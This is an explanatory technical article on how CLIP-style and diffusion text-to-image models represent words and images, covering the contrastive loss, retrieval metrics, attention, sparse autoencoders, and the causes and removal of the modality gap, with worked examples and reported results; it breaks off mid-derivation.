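# How CLIP-style and text-to-image models organise concepts across words and pictures, and what that geometry means for retrieval

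## How CLIP and text-to-image models represent words and pictures

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021 to score how well a piece of text fits an image. It converts the image and the text into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them to compute the score. Researchers treat each embedding as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. People use CLIP and similar later models, such as Google's SigLIP, to search photo collections with typed descriptions and to sort images into categories without training a classifier for them. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion create new images from text prompts. Many of them first process the prompt with a CLIP text encoder, which was trained to match text with images.

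The way these spaces arrange concepts affects what a search returns. If "red" has its own direction, a search engine could add that direction to a query for cars and get red cars. If the embedding records that something is red but not which object, the same query may bring up a grey car in front of a red wall.

### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of an image encoder, which takes pixels, and a text encoder, which takes tokens (words and word fragments). The two networks share no weights and exchange no information before their final projections, which have the same number of dimensions so that the outputs can be compared. Models with this design are called dual encoders, or CLIP-style models. The separation reduces the computation needed for search, because an operator can compute the embeddings of a million photographs once, store them, and run only the text encoder when a query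 arrives.

Before the comparison, CLIP divides each embedding by its own length, so that every vector has length one. The score is then the cosine similarity, which for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

For unit vectors, the denominator is 1, so cosine similarity is just the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and (4, 3) likewise becomes (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Because the division discards length, the score can only use information about an image that is encoded in the direction of its vector.

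### The contrastive loss and its temperature

The developers of CLIP trained it on 400 million image–text pairs, in batches of 32,768 pairs, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. For each batch the training program computes the similarity of every image with every text. This gives a square table whose diagonal holds the true pairs and whose other cells hold mismatches. Training raises the diagonal relative to the rest. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, write out the loss, which specialists call InfoNCE. In the direction from images to texts it is

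$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

$N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $a_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, so $a_{ii}$ is the similarity of a true pair. The fraction is a softmax, which converts the $N$ scores for one image into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the fraction can be treated as the probability of picking the right caption from the batch. Its negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. A second term does the same for each text over all the images, and the final loss is the average of the two.

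The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose an image has cosine similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with a single wrong one. The right caption gets a probability of about 0.51 at $\tau=1$, 0.67 at $\tau=0.07$ and 0.99 at $\tau=0.01$. Common values lie between 0.01 and 1, according to Mager and colleagues. CLIP's temperature is learned during training. It starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, the lowest value allowed by a cap of 100 on the scaling factor $1/\tau$.

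The loss depends only on differences between similarities, because adding the same amount to every $a_{ij}$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. A true pair with a cosine similarity of 0.3 can have almost no loss if all the mismatches are near 0.1 and the temperature is low, so a raw score of 0.3 does not mean a poor match. The loss also allows a modality gap, a separation between the region of image embeddings and the region of text embeddings. The formula treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, so two beach photographs in one batch count as mismatches for each other's captions, even if a person would accept either.

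### Classification and search with the same score

A trained CLIP model can label images with categories that the user chooses after training. The user writes each category into a template such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds the resulting sentences and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled training examples for the task. The sentence embeddings take the place of a trained classifier's output weights.

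Text-to-image search holds the text fixed and ranks a collection of images by the same score. Image-to-text search holds an image fixed and ranks captions. Temperature doesn't affect these rankings, because dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, add mixed retrieval, in which images and texts sit in one index and are ranked together. A given pair has the same score in all four uses, but the candidates it is ranked against differ. A change to the embeddings that shifts all images equally could therefore reorder mixed results without changing an images-only ranking.

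Classification can be measured by top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct. For search, the usual measure is Recall@k, which *Fine-grained Visual Textual Alignment for Cross-Modal Retrieval using Transformer Encoders* (2020) defines as the percentage of queries for which the correct item is among the first k results. If the correct images for four queries rank first, second, third and eighth, Recall@1 is 25%, Recall@5 is 75% and Recall@10 is 100%. Sharma and Saxena average these three scores into a single "Mean Recall".

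Image-to-text search needs an extra scoring rule because popular test sets such as COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, supply five captions per image. For recall at k, *Object-Aware Query Perturbation for Cross-Modal Image-Text Retrieval* (Sogi, Shibata and Terao, 2024) counts a query as a success if at least one of the five captions appears in the top k results. The review *Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023) defines recall at k as the share of all relevant items that appear in the top k. If two of an image's five captions are in the top 5, the query scores 1 by the first definition and 0.4 by the second. The definitions agree for text-to-image search with a single correct image.

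Recall@k has a blunt view of relevance, since an image that nearly fits counts for as little as one that has nothing to do with the query. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) replaces right and wrong with grades, and gives less credit for a good result the further down the list it comes:

$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}.$$

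Here $rel_i$ is the grade of the item at position $i$, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Take a search for "a dog catching a frisbee on a beach" in a tiny collection of three images:

| Position | Image | Grade | Divisor $\log_2(i+1)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dog running on a beach | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A dog catching a frisbee on a beach | 3 | 1.585 | 1.893 |
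| 3 | A parked car | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The ranking's DCG is 2.893. Swapping the first two images would raise it to the ideal value, 3 + 0.631 = 3.631, so the current NDCG is 0.80. Recall@1 for this query is 0, although the first result shows a dog on a beach.

Computing NDCG requires relevance grades, but people rarely grade every caption against every image. *Fine-grained Visual Textual Alignment* derives the grades from text by comparing the query caption with the captions that already belong to each candidate image. An NDCG score computed this way depends partly on the chosen measure of similarity between captions.

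### From a prompt to an image

Most current text-to-image generators are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, and a text encoder turns them into a sequence of vectors, one per token. CLIP search uses a single vector for the whole sentence, whereas a generator usually takes the full sequence. Stable Diffusion 3 uses both, because the single "pooled" vector keeps only coarse information about the text (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*).

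Early text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP-style text encoders. Later models used T5, a language model trained on text alone, and today's use large language models and vision-language models (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, *i1*, 2026). SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, has two text encoders (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux combine CLIP with T5, and Qwen-Image takes its prompt vectors from a vision-language model (*DiTailed*, 2026). Results about CLIP's text encoder therefore apply directly to some generators, but only partly or not at all to others.

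Next comes the denoiser, the network that turns noise into an image. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe that made the approach popular. Take a training image $x_0$, choose a step $t$ between 1 and 1,000 at random, draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so early steps leave the image almost clean and the last ones leave almost nothing of it. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the step number, and training minimises the squared error of its guess at the noise. In a text-to-image model it also receives the prompt vectors $c$, and the loss becomes

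$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\right].$$

The caption carries information about the image under the noise, so a denoiser that uses the caption can make more accurate predictions than one that ignores it.

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrink an image to a small grid, or "latent", and rebuild the image from it. They then run diffusion on the latent. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which shrinks a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32 positions with four numbers each, a 48-fold reduction.

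To generate, the program fills the latent with pure noise and runs the denoiser on it repeatedly, counting $t$ down. Each round takes away part of the predicted noise:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right)+\sigma_t z.$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ applies to the single step $t$ ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to $t$), and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise, added at every step except the last. The model uses the same weights at every step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, but later samplers skip most of them. For example, *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) runs Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50. After the last step, the second half of the autoencoder converts the latent into pixels in one pass.

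Nearly all such systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. In classifier-free guidance, the denoiser runs with the prompt and with an empty one, $\varnothing$, and the program pushes the prediction along the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big).$$

At $s=1$ this is the ordinary prediction, and larger values tie the image more closely to the text. The denoiser can handle the empty prompt because training drops the caption at random for some examples.

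Most newer models replace this noise schedule with a straight path, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. This approach is known as rectified flow. The network predicts the velocity along the path, $\epsilon-x_0$. The prompt, the repeated steps and the final decoding work as before.

### How image positions draw on prompt tokens

Text enters the denoiser through attention, an operation in which each item in one set collects a weighted mixture of information from another set. In the form Rombach and colleagues use,

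$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

Each position of the latent image has a query, a row of $Q$, and each prompt token has a key and a value, a row of $K$ and a row of $V$. All three come from multiplying the position's or token's vector by learned matrices. The dot product of a query and a key measures how relevant the token is to the position. Dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps these products in a workable range. The softmax turns the products for each position into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the value vectors. For the prompt "a cat on a sofa", a position where a cat is taking shape may give most of its weight to "cat". The weights for "cat" across all positions form a coarse heat map of the image.

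This version is called cross-attention because the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from the other. The early Stable Diffusion models use it in their denoiser, a U-Net. A U-Net consists mainly of convolutions, which compute each output from a small neighbourhood of the input. It shrinks the grid in stages, enlarges it again, and links stages of equal size with shortcuts. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes cross-attention layers at several of these resolutions, so the prompt affects coarse layout in some layers and finer detail in others.

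A diffusion transformer works at a single resolution and has no built-in preference for neighbouring positions. Peebles and Xie cut the latent into square patches and turn each into a token, much as a language model does with words. A 32 by 32 latent with 2 by 2 patches becomes 256 tokens, each with a code for its position in the grid. Any token can attend to any other from the first layer on. Their models took a category label as input rather than a sentence. The first text-to-image versions added cross-attention, and most leading models now put text and image tokens into one sequence, as *TIDE* (2026) describes.

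Esser and colleagues designed the multimodal diffusion transformer around that joint sequence. Text and image tokens have separate weights but share one attention operation. Zeng and colleagues call this the dual-stream design, to distinguish it from single-stream models, in which text and image tokens also share weights. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes the joint keys as $K=[K_t;K_v]$ and the values as $V=[V_t;V_v]$, where $t$ and $v$ mark text and visual tokens and the brackets mean concatenation. Text tokens also have queries, so each layer updates the prompt vectors with information from the half-finished image. In a cross-attention model, the prompt vectors stay the same in every layer. The joint design makes it harder to locate a word's meaning inside the generator, because after a few layers the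 vector at the token "cat" depends on the image as well as the text.

### Concepts as directions

Embeddings and activations (the vectors inside a network's layers) have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom has a meaning that a person could name. The linear representation hypothesis holds that recognisable properties correspond to directions in the space. If a unit vector $d$ stands for "red", the dot product $z\cdot d$ measures how much red the embedding $z$ contains, and for positive $\alpha$, $z+\alpha d$ is a redder version of $z$. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) cite a long line of earlier work that supports the hypothesis. They add that the operations networks perform on these vectors are largely linear, which is another reason to expect it.

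The hypothesis combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that a property can be read off along a direction, which researchers test by fitting a linear classifier (a "probe") to examples with and without the property. The second is that moving a vector along that direction changes what the model retrieves or draws, which they test by adding the direction and looking at the output ("steering"). A direction can pass the first test but fail the second if no later layer uses the information, or if the probe picked up a property that tends to accompany the intended one, such as grass with cows.

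A probe also requires someone to name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders search for directions without that. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a vector $z$ from the model under study, converts it into a longer list of coefficients $h$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Yeung and colleagues give the two halves, encoder and decoder, as

$$h=S(W_{\text{enc}}z+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat z=W_{\text{dec}}h+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

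Training chooses the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\|z-\hat z\|^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction, so the second equation expresses the vector as a sum of a few of these directions, each with its own strength, plus a constant.

The function $S$ enforces sparsity in different ways in different versions. ReLU sets negative coefficients to zero, TopK keeps the $k$ largest for each input, and BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so a crowded street scene can use more coefficients than a plain wall. Papadimitriou and colleagues use BatchTopK with a dictionary of 4,096 directions for CLIP-style embeddings. Yeung and colleagues use BatchTopK inside Stable Diffusion with 3,840 directions, about 50 of which are active at a time.

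The training objective has no term for meaning, so researchers name the directions afterwards, usually by looking at the images or captions that activate each one most strongly. A name that fits the top twenty examples may fit the next thousand badly. The result also varies with the random starting point, so a second training run can produce different directions, or the same ones in another order.

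Comparing two dictionaries calls for Hungarian matching, which takes a mismatch score for every possible pair across two sets and finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total. Papadimitriou and colleagues use it to pair dictionary directions. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) uses it to pair the objects in a search query with the objects in a candidate image, scoring each pair as one minus its cosine similarity.

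## Why CLIP keeps image vectors and text vectors apart

CLIP places image vectors and text vectors far apart, even though its training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption. A caption typically lies closer to captions of unrelated pictures than to the photograph it describes.

Researchers usually measure this separation, the modality gap, as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

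$$\vec\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i.$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the unit-length embeddings of image $i$ and its caption. The size of the gap is the length of $\vec\Delta$, which is 0 when the average image and text embeddings coincide. It could reach 2 only if every image were at one point of the sphere and every text at the opposite point. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first described the gap and measured it as 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 image–caption pairs from COCO.

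Image and text vectors are almost completely separate. *U-JEPA* (2026) reports that in OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, on average 99.9% of a COCO item's ten nearest neighbours share its modality. The gap persists in newer models. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures it as a distance of 0.86 for CLIP and 1.13 for both SigLIP and SigLIP 2, using reconstructions of their ImageNet embeddings.

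Distances like these are only a rough guide when comparing models. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that a gap of 0.8 means less if the embeddings spread over the whole sphere than if they occupy a small part of it. The measure also misses some failures completely. If the text embeddings were a rotated copy of the image embeddings, the averages could coincide while every pair was mismatched.

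### Two cones before training starts

Liang and colleagues traced the gap back to untrained networks. They passed COCO photographs through a ResNet, a common type of image network, with random weights. The average cosine similarity between pairs of photographs was 0.99, which means the network mapped them all into a very narrow cone. Trained networks have wider cones, but the average similarity in a trained ResNet was still 0.56. Feeding random noise into the untrained networks also produced cones, so the content of the photographs can't be what causes them.

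The main cause is the nonlinear function between layers. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output vectors can never point in opposite directions. If two vectors at right angles pass through a wide layer with random weights, no bias terms and a ReLU, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.32. A second such layer raises it to about 0.49. Liang and colleagues proved that such a random layer increases similarity with high probability, unless the vectors are already very close. When they removed the nonlinear functions from a small network, the cone mostly disappeared.

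The cone's direction depends on the random initial weights. The same architecture, initialised 25 times and given the same data, produced 25 distinct cones. CLIP's two encoders therefore begin training with a gap between their outputs, and would even if both processed identical images.

To see why training doesn't remove the gap, Liang and colleagues trained two small CLIP models on COCO at a temperature of 0.01. One started from ordinary random weights, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. The initial separation between the cones therefore accounts for part of the final gap, but training can produce a large gap without it.

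### Why a low temperature leaves the gap open

Some of the explanation is in the arithmetic of the loss. Consider a batch of 1,000 pairs in which every matching pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3 and every mismatch has 0.1. The loss is

$$\log\left(1+999\,e^{-0.2/\tau}\right).$$

At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, this loss is about 0.000002. At a temperature of 1, it is about 6.7. Suppose training could move all matching pairs to a similarity of 1 and all mismatched pairs to 0. At temperature 1, the loss would fall noticeably, to 5.9. At 0.01, it could fall by only 0.000002, so training does almost nothing to bring images and captions closer together.

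A model that learns its temperature also has an easier option than closing the gap. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, model the gap as one extra coordinate, with the value $\gamma$ for every image and $-\gamma$ for every text. The other coordinates shrink to keep each vector at length one. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$ without the extra coordinate, the similarity with it is

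$$(1-\gamma^2)\,s_{ij}-\gamma^2.$$

The subtracted $\gamma^2$ is the same for all pairs, so it has no effect on the loss. The gap affects the loss only through the factor $1-\gamma^2$, which shrinks the differences between pairs. A gap of 0.82 corresponds to $\gamma=0.41$ and a factor of 0.83. Closing the gap would enlarge the differences by about 20%, but lowering the temperature by 17% has exactly the same effect on the loss.

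In this model, the temperature changes much faster than the gap does. Yaras and colleagues prove that the gap can shrink no faster than roughly $1/\log(t)^2$, where $t$ is training time. Extending training from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ would lower that bound only fourfold. The proof assumes that every item is already closest to its true partner by some margin, which isn't the case early in training. Even so, when the team trained a CLIP model from scratch on 2,048 COCO pairs for 10,000 steps, the gap followed the predicted curve from about step 100.

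*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how the gap can persist through training, starting from two tight, distant clusters like those the cone effect would produce. A text slightly nearer to the images than the other texts is a strong wrong match for many images at once, so the loss pushes it back. The loss pulls forward texts that are slightly further away, until all the texts are level along the direction of the gap. If every item then has a clear partner, the forces along that direction cancel, and the rest of training aligns the pairs in the remaining directions without closing the gap. In the paper's simulations, the gap survived even when the clusters started out equally spread in all directions, although some earlier work had attributed it to embeddings that use only a few of their dimensions.

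### Captions that leave things out

This explains why a gap would persist, but not why a model that starts without one would open one, as happened in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. Their simulations suggest that mismatches could be the cause. The researchers placed six image–text pairs on a sphere in three-dimensional space, with two of the pairs crossed so that each image was nearer to the other's text. At low temperature, moving the texts towards the images increased the loss. This repulsion disappeared when they uncrossed the pairs or raised the temperature.

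Real captions constantly cause such errors because they omit most of what a photograph shows. Schrodi and colleagues call this information imbalance and consider it the main cause of the gap. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it can't adjust its embedding for whether the caption mentions the dog, the sofa or the colour of the wall. This limits how close the embedding can get to that of the right caption. Once training reaches that limit, it can reduce the loss further only by pushing mismatched images and texts apart. CLIP's loss compares only images with texts, so it never directly pushes two images apart.

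To test whether incomplete captions contribute to the gap between image and text vectors, researchers built a dataset of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They kept the images fixed and changed how many of these properties the captions named. The gap after training was smaller when captions named more properties, and it closed when captions were complete, even though the models had started with a large gap. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training merely preserves the initial cones. The pattern also held for natural photographs. Of three CLIP models trained on about nine million web images with full, half or quarter captions, the one trained with full captions had the smallest gap.

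In another test, Schrodi and colleagues took the model trained on full captions and continued its training on quarter captions, which make the right answer less certain. The gap grew considerably more when they froze the temperature than when they let it change. This agrees with the calculation by Yaras and colleagues, in which gap and temperature can substitute for each other. However, the temperature lowers the model's confidence about all pairs equally, while the embeddings can lower it for individual pictures.

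In *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (January 2026), Cai, Zhang and colleagues weakened the match between images and captions more subtly. They fine-tuned two pretrained OpenCLIP models on COCO, updating only the final projections and the temperature. With a set probability, they swapped an image's caption for one from a different image that shared at least one object category, so a photograph of a dog on a beach might get a caption about a dog in a kitchen.

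| Model | Captions swapped | Gap | Average Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | None | 0.851 | 48.4% |
| ViT-B-16 | All | 1.148 | 29.7% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.845 | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | All | 1.081 | 22.6% |

The gap widened in both models, even though most swapped captions were still roughly on topic. Swapping a quarter of the captions widened it sharply but made retrieval only a little worse. This is probably the most direct evidence that imperfect matching widens the gap in a realistic model, because the photographs and starting weights stayed the same.

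Cai and colleagues also derive a general reason for the effect. With very large batches, the loss contains a term that falls as the distributions of image and text vectors become more different. Training therefore pulls matching pairs together while also pushing the two distributions apart. If the pairs match well enough, the pull between them can make the distributions coincide, but this becomes harder as the matching gets worse.

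### Two encoders with identical weights

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an experiment that replaced the texts with a second set of images, removing any difference between modalities. The experiment was also designed to eliminate the other suspected causes, but a gap still appeared. The paper therefore proposes the name "contrastive gap".

Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with two image encoders that began with the same weights. The gap after training was 0.058 when both encoders always received the same image, and 0.265 when the second received a random crop half the time. So the loss can produce a small gap on its own, but the missing information made it more than four times as large.

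Mager and colleagues ran a related test in July 2026 and attributed more of the gap to the loss. They also gave two encoders identical starting weights, but trained them on handwritten digits at 14 fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 1. Each encoder saw its own randomly rotated, cropped and noisy version of the same digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap grew to 0.75. It shrank steadily at higher temperatures, reaching 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09, then stayed about the same. At low temperatures, a linear classifier could identify which encoder had produced an embedding with 100% accuracy, but at high temperatures it did no better than chance.

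Their explanation starts from what the loss becomes at a very low temperature. For image $i$ it is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i\approx\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is again the cosine similarity of items $i$ and $j$. This is zero when the right partner scores highest. When a wrong one does, the penalty is its lead divided by the temperature. Suppose that the right caption scores 0.30, a wrong one scores 0.35 and the temperature is 0.01. The full loss for these two candidates is about 5.0. Halving all differences in similarity leaves the wrong caption in front but cuts the loss to 2.6. An image that gets its caption right by the same margin pays only 0.07 for this change. If some errors are unavoidable, training can therefore lower the loss by making all the candidates look more alike from where the image sits. Packing them into a tight cluster some distance away does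 that.

### The xNCE loss

Mager and colleagues concluded that the loss should also compare items of the same modality. Their version, xNCE, swaps the image and text embeddings in a chosen share of the pairs before computing the similarity table. The matching pairs on the diagonal stay the same, but some of the mismatches now compare two images or two texts. If all the texts sit in a tight cluster, these comparisons have high similarities and raise the loss, so training no longer favours packing each modality together.

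On the digits, xNCE reduced the gap at a temperature of 0.01 from 0.75 to 0.09. Mager and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on COCO:

| Loss | Gap | Recall@1, image to text | Recall@1, text to image | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learned temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 75.5% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 47.9% | 15.5% |
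| xNCE, 1% of pairs exchanged | 0.12 | 75.8% | 75.5% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% of pairs exchanged | 0.05 | 75.2% | 75.4% | 46.3% |

Raising the temperature closed the gap but ruined search and classification. Exchanging 1% of the pairs removed most of the gap with almost no loss in retrieval performance, and ImageNet accuracy rose by two points. But exchanging half the pairs lowered ImageNet accuracy below that of the ordinary loss. The xNCE runs also started at a temperature of 0.02, which may explain some of the improvement. All four models started from weights trained with the ordinary loss, so it is still unclear how xNCE performs when training a large model from scratch.

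### Off-centre shells

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, studied the embeddings before CLIP scales them to length one. In the 512-dimensional version of CLIP, the image embeddings form a thin shell around their average, at a distance of about 7.6 with little variation. The shell is an ellipsoid because the embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Text embeddings form a separate shell, and neither shell is centred on the origin. A few coordinates account for most of this offset, and two of the 512 are enough to separate every COCO image from every caption.

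Levi and Gilboa suggest that the shift helps CLIP with ordinary scenes. A beach photograph may fit many of the captions that the loss treats as mismatches. Such an image is best placed where it is moderately similar to everything, so that no single comparison adds much to the loss. A shell centred on the origin has no such position, because every point on it is close to some points and opposite others. On a shifted shell, points in the direction of the average are fairly similar to all the rest.

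They call an item's average cosine similarity to all other items in a collection its *conformity*:

$$C(v_j)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(v_j,v_k).$$

An image's conformity is its average similarity to the other images in a collection. In COCO, images with high conformity show scenes that could be from anywhere, while those with low conformity show distinctive people or objects. Cosine similarity to the average embedding predicts conformity almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9998. This is expected, because averaging a vector's dot products with many others gives the same result as taking one dot product with their average. Conformity therefore takes little compute to calculate.

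Conformity also gives a possible reason for having two shells. A commonplace photograph can have an unusual caption, so the image belongs near the image average while the text belongs far from the text average. This can't happen if the image and text share one location. When Levi and Gilboa moved the image shell towards or away from the origin, the conformity distributions of images and texts agreed best near the position CLIP had learned, and the total loss was also lowest near there. Moving the shell to the origin helped the pairs that CLIP already matched correctly and hurt the ones it got wrong, much as the argument by Mager and colleagues implies. But these measurements were made on a trained model, so they show that the arrangement suits the loss, not that uneven conformity caused it.

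### Which explanations fit together

Most of these causes are compatible because they act at different points. The cones set the initial distance between the modalities. Imperfect matching then makes the loss favour keeping them apart or separating them further, and a low temperature strengthens this effect by magnifying the penalty for each error. A low temperature also removes most of the pressure to close the gap once the pairs are in the right order. Neither low temperature nor mismatched inputs alone are enough to produce a large gap. Mager and colleagues found that their digit encoders overlapped at high temperatures even though the inputs differed. In Schrodi and colleagues' experiment, the encoders stayed close together when the inputs were identical.

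The main disagreement is over whether the data or the loss causes the gap. Mager and colleagues attribute it to the loss, not the data. In their experiment, both encoders received equally distorted digits, which shows that a gap doesn't require one modality to be richer than the other. The data may still matter, because each encoder saw details that the other lacked, and their derivation assumes that some errors are unavoidable. The experiment is still consistent with a weaker form of the claim by Schrodi and colleagues, that a large gap requires information the two modalities don't share, whichever has more of it.

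The contrastive loss may not cause all of the separation either. *U-JEPA* presents a model that learns by prediction instead of contrast, yet 81.4% of nearest neighbours in that model still share a modality, compared with about 50% if images and texts were fully mixed. We don't know how much each cause contributes to the gap in CLIP itself. The largest controlled training run, the caption experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, used about nine million pairs, while CLIP used 400 million.

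## What removing the separation does to classification and search

Whether the modality gap causes errors depends on what a search ranks together. Take the model by Yaras and colleagues, in which one extra coordinate separates the modalities, and set that coordinate to 0.6 for images and −0.6 for texts. Image $i$ is then $(0.8u_i,\,0.6)$ and its caption is $(0.8u_i,\,-0.6)$, where the unit vector $u_i$ stands for the content. If unrelated items have content vectors at right angles, an image gets these scores:

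| Image compared with | From the content | From the last coordinate | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own caption | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| An unrelated caption | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| An unrelated image | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A search that ranks only captions works perfectly, because every caption's score drops by the same 0.36. But if images and captions share one index, every unrelated image outranks the right caption. Deleting the last coordinate fixes the mixed search and leaves the captions-only ranking unchanged.

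In real embeddings, however, items of the same modality differ in their position along the gap, and those differences affect the ranking. Removing those differences can therefore make an ordinary search worse.

### Four operations called gap removal

Sharma and Saxena compared four operations that researchers have all described as removing the gap, applying them to embeddings from CLIP and SigLIP models without retraining the models. For each of 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, they found the direction $v$ along which the pooled image and text embeddings vary most. This direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image average and the text average. The gap between the averages therefore lies almost entirely along one direction, much like the single extra coordinate in the example.

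In the table, $\beta_z=z\cdot v$ is the position of embedding $z$ along this direction, $\bar\beta_m$ is the average position for modality $m$, and $\mu_m$ is the modality's average embedding. Mean Recall runs from 0 to 1.

| Operation | New embedding | Classification accuracy | Standard search, Mean Recall | Mixed search, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset subtraction | $z-\bar\beta_m v$ | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
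| Projection | $z-\beta_z v$ | −2.13 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Projection with rescaling | $z-\beta_z v$, scaled to length one | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Full mean-centring | $z-\mu_m$, scaled to length one | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

All four operations improved mixed search and hurt standard search, but only full mean-centring improved classification. The size of the remaining gap can't explain these differences, because projection deletes the same coordinate with or without rescaling, yet rescaling made the loss in classification accuracy more than four times as large.

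The direction of these effects is more dependable than their size. Sharma and Saxena also predicted the results for an OpenCLIP model with a different architecture before testing it. They got the sign right for 10 of 12 effects but ranked the operations correctly for only one of the three tasks.

### How position along the gap enters the score

Let $x_\perp$ and $t_\perp$ be what remains of an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$ after projection. Their similarity is $x_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\beta_x\beta_t$. Splitting each position into the average for its modality and the item's own deviation, $\beta_x=\bar\beta_{\text{img}}+r_x$ and $\beta_t=\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}+r_t$, gives

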